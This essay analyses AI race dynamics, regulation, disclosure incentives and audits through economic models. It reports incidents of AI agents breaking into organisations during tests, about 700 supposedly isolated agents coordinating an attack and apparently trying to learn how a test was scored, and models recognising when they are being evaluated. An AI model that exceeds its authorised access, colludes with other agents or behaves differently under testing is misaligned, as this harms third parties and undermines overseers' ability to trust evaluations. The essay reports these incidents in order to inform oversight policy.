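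*Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms can never resume after stopping, and that finished systems pose no danger once both firms have stopped. If finished systems stayed dangerous, stopping would not remove the existing risk, so only the extra risk from going further would restrain firms. Firms that already faced a severe risk would have little left to lose. This exception may well apply to AI. Gan assumes that half of the hazard in his model comes from systems already in use.

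### Keeping level with safety research

Developers could also slow down without stopping permanently. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety research, which avoids the risk entirely.

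Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is the same however far ahead the leader is, permanent pacing cannot last when the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium when it is above (1−g)α. In between, both are possible. With an invented α of 20 percent a year and β of 10 percent, the ranges are:

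| Speed of safety research | Racing | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | Hazard below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Three quarters of their top speed | Hazard below 2.5% a year | 2.5% to 5% | Above 5% |

In this model, faster safety research favours restraint because it raises the speed at which firms can advance without any danger, so they give up less by pacing themselves. In Gan's model, it instead makes every speed less dangerous, which gives developers less reason to wait and speeds up the race. Gan's assumption seems closer to today's methods, which make misbehaviour rarer but don't eliminate it.

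Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its new models until release can build a lead before its rival notices. With the figures in the first row (a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a hazard of 6 percent), pacing can last only if firms hide their models for no more than about two years. At a hazard of 8 percent, the limit rises to about eight years.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a candidate. Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development in September 2026, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon voiced support, though that is easy to do before anyone has to slow down.

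### Stopping alone

In Gan's model, a developer that cuts its research share to 0.06 percent on its own lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent. Its two rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent. Gan notes that the drop in risk is only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve, but one developer in three could hardly expect to achieve much more. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the rivals' business, a slight slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

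OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached other organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another incident. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

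Developers evidently do sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. But these pauses followed trouble with the developers' own systems, which gave them private reasons to stop, and covered only particular models or kinds of training. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in early September, so it gave up far less than a developer that stops nearly all its research would.

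Rivals did not visibly hold back either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have done most of the work on these models before OpenAI's September pause, so the launch dates are weak evidence of how they responded to it. To find out, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each company used for capability research before and after the pause.

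## What changes when there are few developers instead of many emitters?

An outsider seeking those figures would have only a handful of companies to ask. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much computing power five frontier developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Economists designed the carbon price for millions of emitters. With five developers, a regulator can use more direct tools, but each developer is big enough to sway the regulator and change what its rivals do.

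### The industry in late 2026

The chips have few owners too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. More than 70 percent of AI computing power is in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Staying at the frontier is also getting more expensive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in 2023.

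These few companies do not control all of AI. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a regulator who counts a cloud company's chips still doesn't know how many of them are training frontier models. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A survey of 200 companies, cited in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026), found that open-weight models account for more than a third of companies' AI use, measured in tokens.

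A few developers decide when a dangerous ability first appears, but within months thousands of people may be able to download a model that has it. Misuse would then have many possible sources, as emissions do. The small number of developers matters most for dangers that come from building and first using the strongest systems, such as loss of control.

### Watching and bargaining

With five developers, a regulator can visit the data centres, ask cloud companies how many chips each customer uses, and set a limit for each developer. But the cloud companies have invested billions in the developers, so they are not neutral sources.

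A small number of parties also makes bargaining possible. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people can sometimes settle an externality among themselves. If a factory's smoke costs its only neighbour 5,000 dollars a year and a filter costs 3,000 a year, the two can agree on a filter whichever of them the law favours, and the law decides only who pays for it. But to reach a deal they need clear rights, and it must cost less than 2,000 dollars a year to negotiate and enforce.

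AI developers could gain far more from a deal. With the invented stakes used earlier (three businesses worth $200 billion each and a prize of $600 billion), Gan's formula gives the three developers a combined expected value of $287 billion if they race and about $950 billion under the common rule. Each would gain about $220 billion from a deal, before subtracting the cost of enforcing it.

Direct deals between developers may be expensive. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* assumes they are too expensive, because developers would have to agree on how to share intellectual property and then check on each other. It proposes that a regulator broker the deals for a fee and exclude any developer that bypasses it from later deals. But developers that pool computing and data also progress faster, which adds to the risk of catastrophe. The fee would have to cover exactly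 that added risk, so the regulator would again have to put a price on catastrophe.

Competition law is another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that this may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord does not limit anyone's speed. He notes that US guidance already weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. He thinks a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output because it leaves more computing for customers. He does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

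The terms of a deal between developers matter as much as its legality. If all three developers in Gan's model raised the share of their computing used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, they would use the other 75 percent for capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

Even a well-designed deal among developers would leave out nearly everyone at risk. Suppose a year's delay costs the developers 30 billion dollars, saves them 20 billion in expected losses from catastrophe, and saves everyone else 500 billion. The developers would reject the delay because they would lose 10 billion on net. Everyone else would gain by paying them 11 billion to accept it, but eight billion people cannot negotiate a contract, and each would rather let the others pay. Governments can bargain for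 their citizens, which is one reason to fund governance even where the developers are willing to negotiate.

### Influence and reaction

An industry with few firms can lobby more effectively than one with many. Suppose a rule costs the industry 10 billion dollars a year. If 10,000 equal firms share the cost, each loses 1 million, and a firm that paid for a lobbying campaign would mostly benefit others. If five firms share it, each loses 2 billion, and any one of them would profit from spending 100 million to lower the rule's chances by ten percentage points. Politicians also have reason to listen to companies that invest heavily. According to Understanding AI, the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle equalled 2.3 percent of US economic output in the first nine months of 2026.

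Developers also react to each other, because one that slows down changes its rivals' chances of winning the prize. In Gan's model, the rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down too only if

Π / B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B the value of one developer's business and N the number of developers. With two developers the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times one business, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. A donor who persuades one of five developers to slow down a little may therefore make the other four speed up.

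Market power can also make the standard tax wrong. James Buchanan showed in 1969 that taxing a monopolist for the full harm it does can leave society worse off, because a monopolist already keeps its price high by selling too little. Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $20 of harm to bystanders.

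| Market | Tax per unit | Units sold | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | none | 80 | 1,600 |
| Many competing sellers | 20 | 60 | 1,800 |
| One seller | none | 40 | 1,600 |
| One seller | 20 | 30 | 1,350 |

The best quantity is 60 units. The tax brings competing sellers down to it, but pushes the monopolist further below it. If each unit did 60 dollars of harm, the monopolist would sell too much and a tax would help, but the right rate would be 40 dollars, not 60.

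For AI, Buchanan's argument applies mainly to ordinary harms, such as strain on electricity supplies. The expected harm from a catastrophe could be so large that correcting for the monopolist's markup would hardly change the tax. Market power also affects research differently from sales. A monopolist holds back sales, but the hope of becoming one makes developers do research faster.

### How many developers?

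If racing is the main problem, having fewer developers might seem better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

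In a simple contest, a firm gains proportionally more from speeding up when it has many rivals, because they start with more of the total chance of winning. Suppose a firm's chance of coming first equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equally fast firms speeds up by a tenth, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, or by about 5 percent of its starting value. If one of ten equally fast firms does so, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, or by about 9 percent of its starting value.

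Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms still race although they expect AGI to make them worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 1 trillion dollars to the winner and a catastrophe would cost it 4 trillion. A firm that achieves AGI then expects a net loss if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 20 percent. If the risk is 15 percent with three firms and 25 percent with four, the critical size lies between three and four. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms keep going because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's rivals race for the same reason.

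How a tax or subsidy on computing affects safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms can do more safety work, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax that leaves developers with less computing could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few of them. Nobody has shown whether today's market of five developers is above or below the critical size.

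In some circumstances, the model supports mergers, rules on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, and a careful public AI project. If one firm in the model credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Firms that call for regulation may therefore simply want relief from the pressure to keep up, according to UChicago Harris.

Gan gives each new developer its own computing instead of dividing a fixed total. In his main version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many developers there are, so each developer accounts for less of it as the industry grows. In an alternative version, each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own. The table shows the racing hurdle in both versions. The figures for five developers and those in the last column follow from his formulas.

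| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Risk of catastrophe | Hurdle if each developer adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% | 7.5 |

In the main version, each extra rival gives a developer more to gain by hurrying and a smaller share of the danger. In the alternative version, a developer's share of the danger stays the same but its chance of winning the prize shrinks as more developers enter, so the hurdle falls beyond three developers. Total risk still rises with every newcomer in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five developers, because each adds another system that can fail.

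The alternative seems more realistic, since a fourth developer's models would not make the other three's any safer. More developers therefore probably mean more risk in this model, but each developer doesn't necessarily race harder.

### The case against consolidation

These models include the risk of catastrophe but leave out what a single dominant developer might do with its position. A company that alone controlled AI systems more capable than any human scientist could charge what it liked, and a government that depended on those systems could hardly threaten to shut the company down. Employees who objected to its conduct would have no competing laboratory to move to, and there would be no rival with a reason to expose its mistakes.

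One developer would also be a single point of failure, but several developers are safer than one only if they catch each other's errors before release. Suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a fatal flaw in its own system. If three developers also test one another's systems and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same flaw is 0.8 percent. But if they don't test one another's systems and one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, having three developers raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 49 percent.

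Consolidation could also intensify the race beforehand, because developers who expected the government to let only one of them continue would compete harder to be that one. In Gan's model, if the prize rose from half to three quarters of everything at stake, the three developers would put 95 percent of their computing into research and the risk would reach 81 percent.

A common rule would lower the risk more than a merger would, without these drawbacks. In Gan's main version, going from three developers to two lowers the risk to 53 percent. With three developers, the risk is 6 percent under the best common rule and 47 percent under one that delays arrival by at most a year. Some consolidation may happen anyway. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first.

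### When the rival is abroad

A national rule binds only the developers in its jurisdiction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to its model. This follower starts six months behind the leading country, never chooses to slow down, and learns about safety half as fast. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

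The leader can apply different rules to its own industry. One is a risk ceiling, and another makes researchers work with an AI model several months older than the newest one. Considered alone, these two rules lower the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. With the follower racing, both raise the risk to the world:

| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe from the leader | Catastrophe from the follower | Total | Total if both countries must finish |
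|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of computing for safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for research and 25% for safety throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |

The first two rules fail because of their timing. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month race. The ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader mostly in those months, which gives the follower time to catch up and run equally powerful systems with less knowledge of how to control them. The other rules spread the delay over the whole period, put it at the start, or cause no delay.

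The result also depends on when the danger ends. The first three columns of figures assume that it ends everywhere once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its system to protect the world. Under that assumption, a leader that slows down near the end prolongs the danger from both countries. If each country's systems stay dangerous until that country finishes, the race already carries a 99 percent risk, and the ceiling barely changes it.

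Climate economists call a milder version of this problem carbon leakage. When one country taxes emissions, some factories move abroad, and lower demand for fuel at home makes it cheaper elsewhere. In most economic models, the resulting rise in emissions abroad cancels between 5 and 30 percent of the cut at home. In Gan's table, the risk ceiling cuts the leader's contribution by 18 percentage points and raises the follower's by 34, a leakage of about 190 percent. This can happen even if the follower attracts no business or research, as long as it keeps developing AI.

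A country can counter carbon leakage with a tariff on the carbon in its imports, but it cannot put a tariff on a dangerous system that stays abroad. It can instead slow the follower, for example by restricting chip sales or guarding its own developers' secrets. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would let the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12 and lower the total risk from 29 to 18 percent.

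### A pause between two countries

Two governments may bargain more successfully with each other than each would with its rival's companies. In Gan's model, both countries can pause together for longer than the leader can pause alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers the total risk to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but only to 79 percent if it lasts until both finish.

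Each country would be tempted to continue in secret. Let C be a country's payoff from keeping the pause, S its payoff from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and R its payoff from an open race. If the other side has w months to discover an advance and respond, a pause can last only if inspectors make on average m discoveries a month during an advance, where

ln[(S − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / k

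and k is the cost to each country of raising m by one. The left side is the monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable. The right side is the most that either country would pay for, since beyond that it would rather race.

With Gan's illustrative values of 2.5 for C, 3.2 for S, 1.0 for R and 27 for k, the two sides are equal when w is 6.9 months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding computing power, so it would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. The pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

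Two countries with equal computing power, one still six months behind the other, could not agree at all at this cost of monitoring, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. The dates are also sensitive to the assumed risk. Gan's payoffs assume a milder risk than his 75 percent scenario. With that scenario's risks, restarting the race would at first be too dangerous for the threat to be believable, and a pause would be sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

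With the milder payoffs, a promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost would rule out a pause from the start.

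## What do developers know that regulators do not?

Inspectors can monitor a pause between two countries by looking for data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. A regulator has much less evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. A tax office can calculate emissions from fuel sales, without inspecting cars, because a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. There is no similar formula for calculating a model's danger from the computing power that went into it.

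Lawmakers use computing power to decide which developers a law covers. California, New York and Illinois regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU sets its threshold at a tenth of that, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. These thresholds help officials decide which models to examine, but officials can learn little from them about how dangerous those models are. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Adding those safeguards would probably have made the agent less dangerous while barely changing the computing power used to train it.

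An information asymmetry exists when developers know, or could easily find out, things about their systems that regulators cannot. It is a separate failure because correcting the others does not remove it. Even if a government knew the right price for each unit of hazard and could make developers pay it, it would still need to know how much hazard each developer creates, and it would have to get that figure from the developer who owes the money. Damages paid after an accident partly avoid this problem because the harm is then visible, but nobody can collect them after the worst accidents.

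### Four kinds of ignorance

| What the regulator does not know | Example | Does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | A model failed a test for helping with biological weapons | Yes |
| Hidden actions | Staff and computing assigned to safety work on products instead | Yes |
| Facts the developer avoids learning | Old training logs contain break-ins that nobody has looked for | No, but it could find out cheaply |
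| Facts nobody knows | Whether today's training methods will control a much stronger model | No |

Only research can uncover facts that nobody knows, because even an inspector with access to every file would not find them. Such facts are not an information asymmetry. The other three kinds call for different inspections. For example, a regulator can uncover a hidden fact by demanding one document, but has to keep watching for hidden actions, because a developer can move its staff back to product work the day after a visit.

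A badly designed disclosure rule can give developers a reason not to learn about flaws in their models. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, which the developer would have to report, losing $1 billion to a delayed launch. If regulators treat untested models like models that passed, the test costs the developer $310 million on average and brings it no benefit, so the developer will skip it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that forcing sellers to disclose whatever they know can lead them to learn less. A rule that requires developers to disclose test results therefore needs to require the tests too.

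### Why silence may not give a developer away

In theory, a government might not need to force developers to disclose their risks. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose four developers know that the yearly risks from their systems are 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. The regulator restricts each developer according to its expected risk, and at first assumes that a silent developer has the average risk of 2.5 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent disclose their risks to avoid being treated as average. The two that remain silent now average 3.5 percent, so the developer at 3 percent discloses too. Only the developer at 4 percent is still silent, so the regulator can infer its risk. Economists call this process unravelling.

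Unravelling works only if the regulator knows that every developer has results to publish. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a firm with bad news can otherwise pass for a firm with no news. Suppose there are eight developers, two each at 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent risk, and only one of each pair has run any tests. The tested developers at 1 and 2 percent publish. The silent group then consists of the four untested developers and the tested ones at 3 and 4 percent, with an average risk of 2.83 percent. The two tested developers in this group look safer than they are, so neither has a reason to publish.

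Markets with much simpler products show the same pattern. A 2000 study by Alan Mathios compared American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings had carried labels voluntarily, while most of the fattier ones had not. Once the law required labels, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had evidently not inferred from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were.

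Testing an AI model is expensive, unlike measuring the fat in food, and a full account of the test may teach rivals something about how the developer built the model, whereas a fat figure doesn't reveal the recipe. A developer can also choose which of many tests to publish, or adjust a test until the model passes. Disclosure also depends on silence having consequences, but no US regulator can yet delay a release because a developer said too little. Leading developers do publish long, useful safety reports that include unflattering results, but outsiders cannot tell what is missing from them.

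### What a lie is worth

Fines can make honesty pay if they are large enough. Suppose a developer gains 5 billion dollars by understating a model's risk, because it can then release the model sooner. Audits catch one such lie in four. The developer expects to pay a quarter of any fine, so the fine must be at least 20 billion dollars to deter it. In general, a fine F deters a lie worth G if

p × F ≥ G

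where p is the chance that an audit catches it.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for offences including giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 70 billion dollars, the maximum is 2.1 billion dollars.

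| Share of lies that audits catch | Smallest fine that deters | Expected fine at the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 billion dollars | 0.21 billion dollars |
| 25% | 20 billion dollars | 0.53 billion dollars |
| 50% | 10 billion dollars | 1.05 billion dollars |
| 100% | 5 billion dollars | 2.1 billion dollars |

Even if audits caught every lie, the developer would still gain $2.9 billion by lying. Hiring more auditors would not deter it unless lawmakers also raised the maximum fine, to about 7 percent of turnover if audits catch every lie and 29 percent if they catch one in four. American penalties are even smaller. California's frontier AI law caps them at $1 million per violation.

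The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger deterrent than the fine. If a withdrawal wiped out the whole 5 billion gain and the developer also paid the maximum fine, a developer caught lying would end up 7.1 billion worse off than one whose lie went undetected. Audits would then have to catch at least 70 percent of lies to deter developers from lying. The example leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which may worry a developer more than any fine.

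### What came to light in 2026

The Medicare break-in is unusually well documented because Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age reported the dates. The agent, asked to research medical spending, entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, they emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in nine days later.

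| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days | Nobody, though OpenAI had the records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, technical staff at Services Australia |

Only the middle period fits the usual picture of a company withholding what it knows. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact technical staff. That may be true, and the delay would then have come from confusion. Even so, Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and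 criminal penalties*. OpenAI was free to wait. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that telling the government was at their discretion.

OpenAI has since shown it can be quicker. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. It is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but outsiders cannot verify this.

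Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). By the end of September, it had reported four cases of unauthorised access (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A regulator could not tell from these dates alone whether Anthropic had known about the breaches for months without disclosing them or had only just looked for them.

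Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. No outsider could have learned any of this from the size of OpenAI's data centres, and METR's account came six weeks after the attack, too late to stop it.

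Tests themselves may be misleading. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and clean their exhaust only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions while driving them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well do better.

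Volkswagen's engineers knew that their cars were programmed to pollute less during emissions tests. An AI model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use without anyone intending it, and then the test results mislead the developer too. A regulator would learn little from an honest report of those results, so some of the money for oversight should go to researchers who design better tests and to monitoring models in ordinary use.

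### Which remedy reveals what

A duty to report incidents gives regulators facts that a developer's staff already know. From January 2028, Illinois will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape oversight, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deadline runs from when the developer has reason to believe that an incident happened, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. In the Medicare case, this rule would have cut the 29 days to three and left the 54 days before them unchanged. An incident that harmed nobody might not have been reportable.

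Australia's government wants developers to look harder for harmful conduct by their models. In November 2026 it announced a regulator that could punish companies for slow reporting or for refusing independent checks of their models. An official review also suggested making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps against such conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under such a law, a developer could not protect itself by leaving its logs unread. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which removes one reason to stay silent. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

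Employees are well placed to reveal hidden actions because they know which teams lost computing time and which tests a manager cancelled. California already protects staff who report catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois will forbid retaliation and require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels. But employees often own shares, and a delayed release may cost them a lot of money, which could discourage them from reporting.

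Audits can cover both facts and actions, but only those within the audit's terms. Illinois is the first state to require audits every year. New York requires a single audit, when a developer grows large enough to fall under its law, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass easily. Two state offices will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. Illinois will also forbid material falsehoods about catastrophic risk from January 2027, a year before the audits begin, but a developer can comply by saying nothing until the other duties start.

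The European Commission can demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations of their models, with access to the source code if necessary. These evaluations can uncover facts that a developer has avoided learning. A request for documents is less powerful because officials have to know what to ask for. In August 2026, nobody at Services Australia would have thought to ask OpenAI about an unreleased agent.

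Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, could see directly when a safety team lost half its computers or when nobody had read the logs of a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, commits Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These are only promises, so a company that dislikes what the evaluators find could end their access. A law that guaranteed access would make the evaluators more useful.

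The White House Accord relies mainly on the companies that signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of reports

The accord names no official auditor or common testing method. Because the reports go to each company's board, the accord may inform directors more than it informs the government. President Trump called it "morally binding", but as Gan points out, it sets no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer would still gain just as much from speeding up.

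| Remedy | Hidden facts | Hidden actions | Avoided facts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, once staff know them | Rarely | No | Law in California; New York follows in January 2027 and Illinois in 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Law in California; Illinois follows in 2028 |
| Yearly audits | Within the audit's terms | Partly | Only if auditors run tests | Illinois from 2028 |
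| EU requests and evaluations | Yes | Partly | Yes, through evaluations | Law |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they may run tests | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House Accord | To the auditor and the board | To the auditor and the board | No clear duty to look | Voluntary |

Congress may still change this. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors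 with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Using AI this way is one of the most important hidden actions, because it could shorten a race without any visible new data centre. Nobody has yet published the full text of the new version.

### When capability work carries a safety label

Information asymmetry also makes subsidies for safety research less effective. The government has to decide which work counts as safety research, but the developer knows much better than any official why it is doing that work. Suppose the government pays half the cost of safety research, and a developer already plans to spend 400 million dollars on training models to match people's preferences because customers like the result. If the developer calls this safety research, it collects 200 million dollars for work it would have done anyway.

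Quotas have the same weakness. Suppose a law requires developers to spend 25 percent of their computing on safety. In Gan's calibration, half of what safety researchers normally learn needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing they get. Relative to the usual 5 percent share, a share s makes them learn faster by the factor

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

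If the full 25 percent is real safety work, learning runs 1.62 times as fast as before. If only 10 percent is, and the other 15 percent is capability work labeled as safety, learning runs 1.21 times as fast. Society then gets a third of the improvement it expected, and capability research also speeds up.

Developers could evade a common rule on speed in the same way, by relabelling projects, since the rule limits the share of computing that goes to capability research. A cap on all training would need no labels, but it would also restrict genuine safety experiments. Auditors could instead sample projects and ask who requested each one, what the team would count as success and where the results went. That would expose crude relabelling but would not settle honest disputes, such as the one over reinforcement learning from human feedback. Regulators are also unsure how much genuine safety research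 achieves, but so are developers.

A donor can avoid part of the problem by paying researchers outside the companies, who have fewer products to improve. A government can pay for results that outsiders have checked, rather than for the hours or computing time that the developer reports.

### The costs of looking inside

In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. The summary of an article in *Schellman CEO* by Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such audits, includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?"

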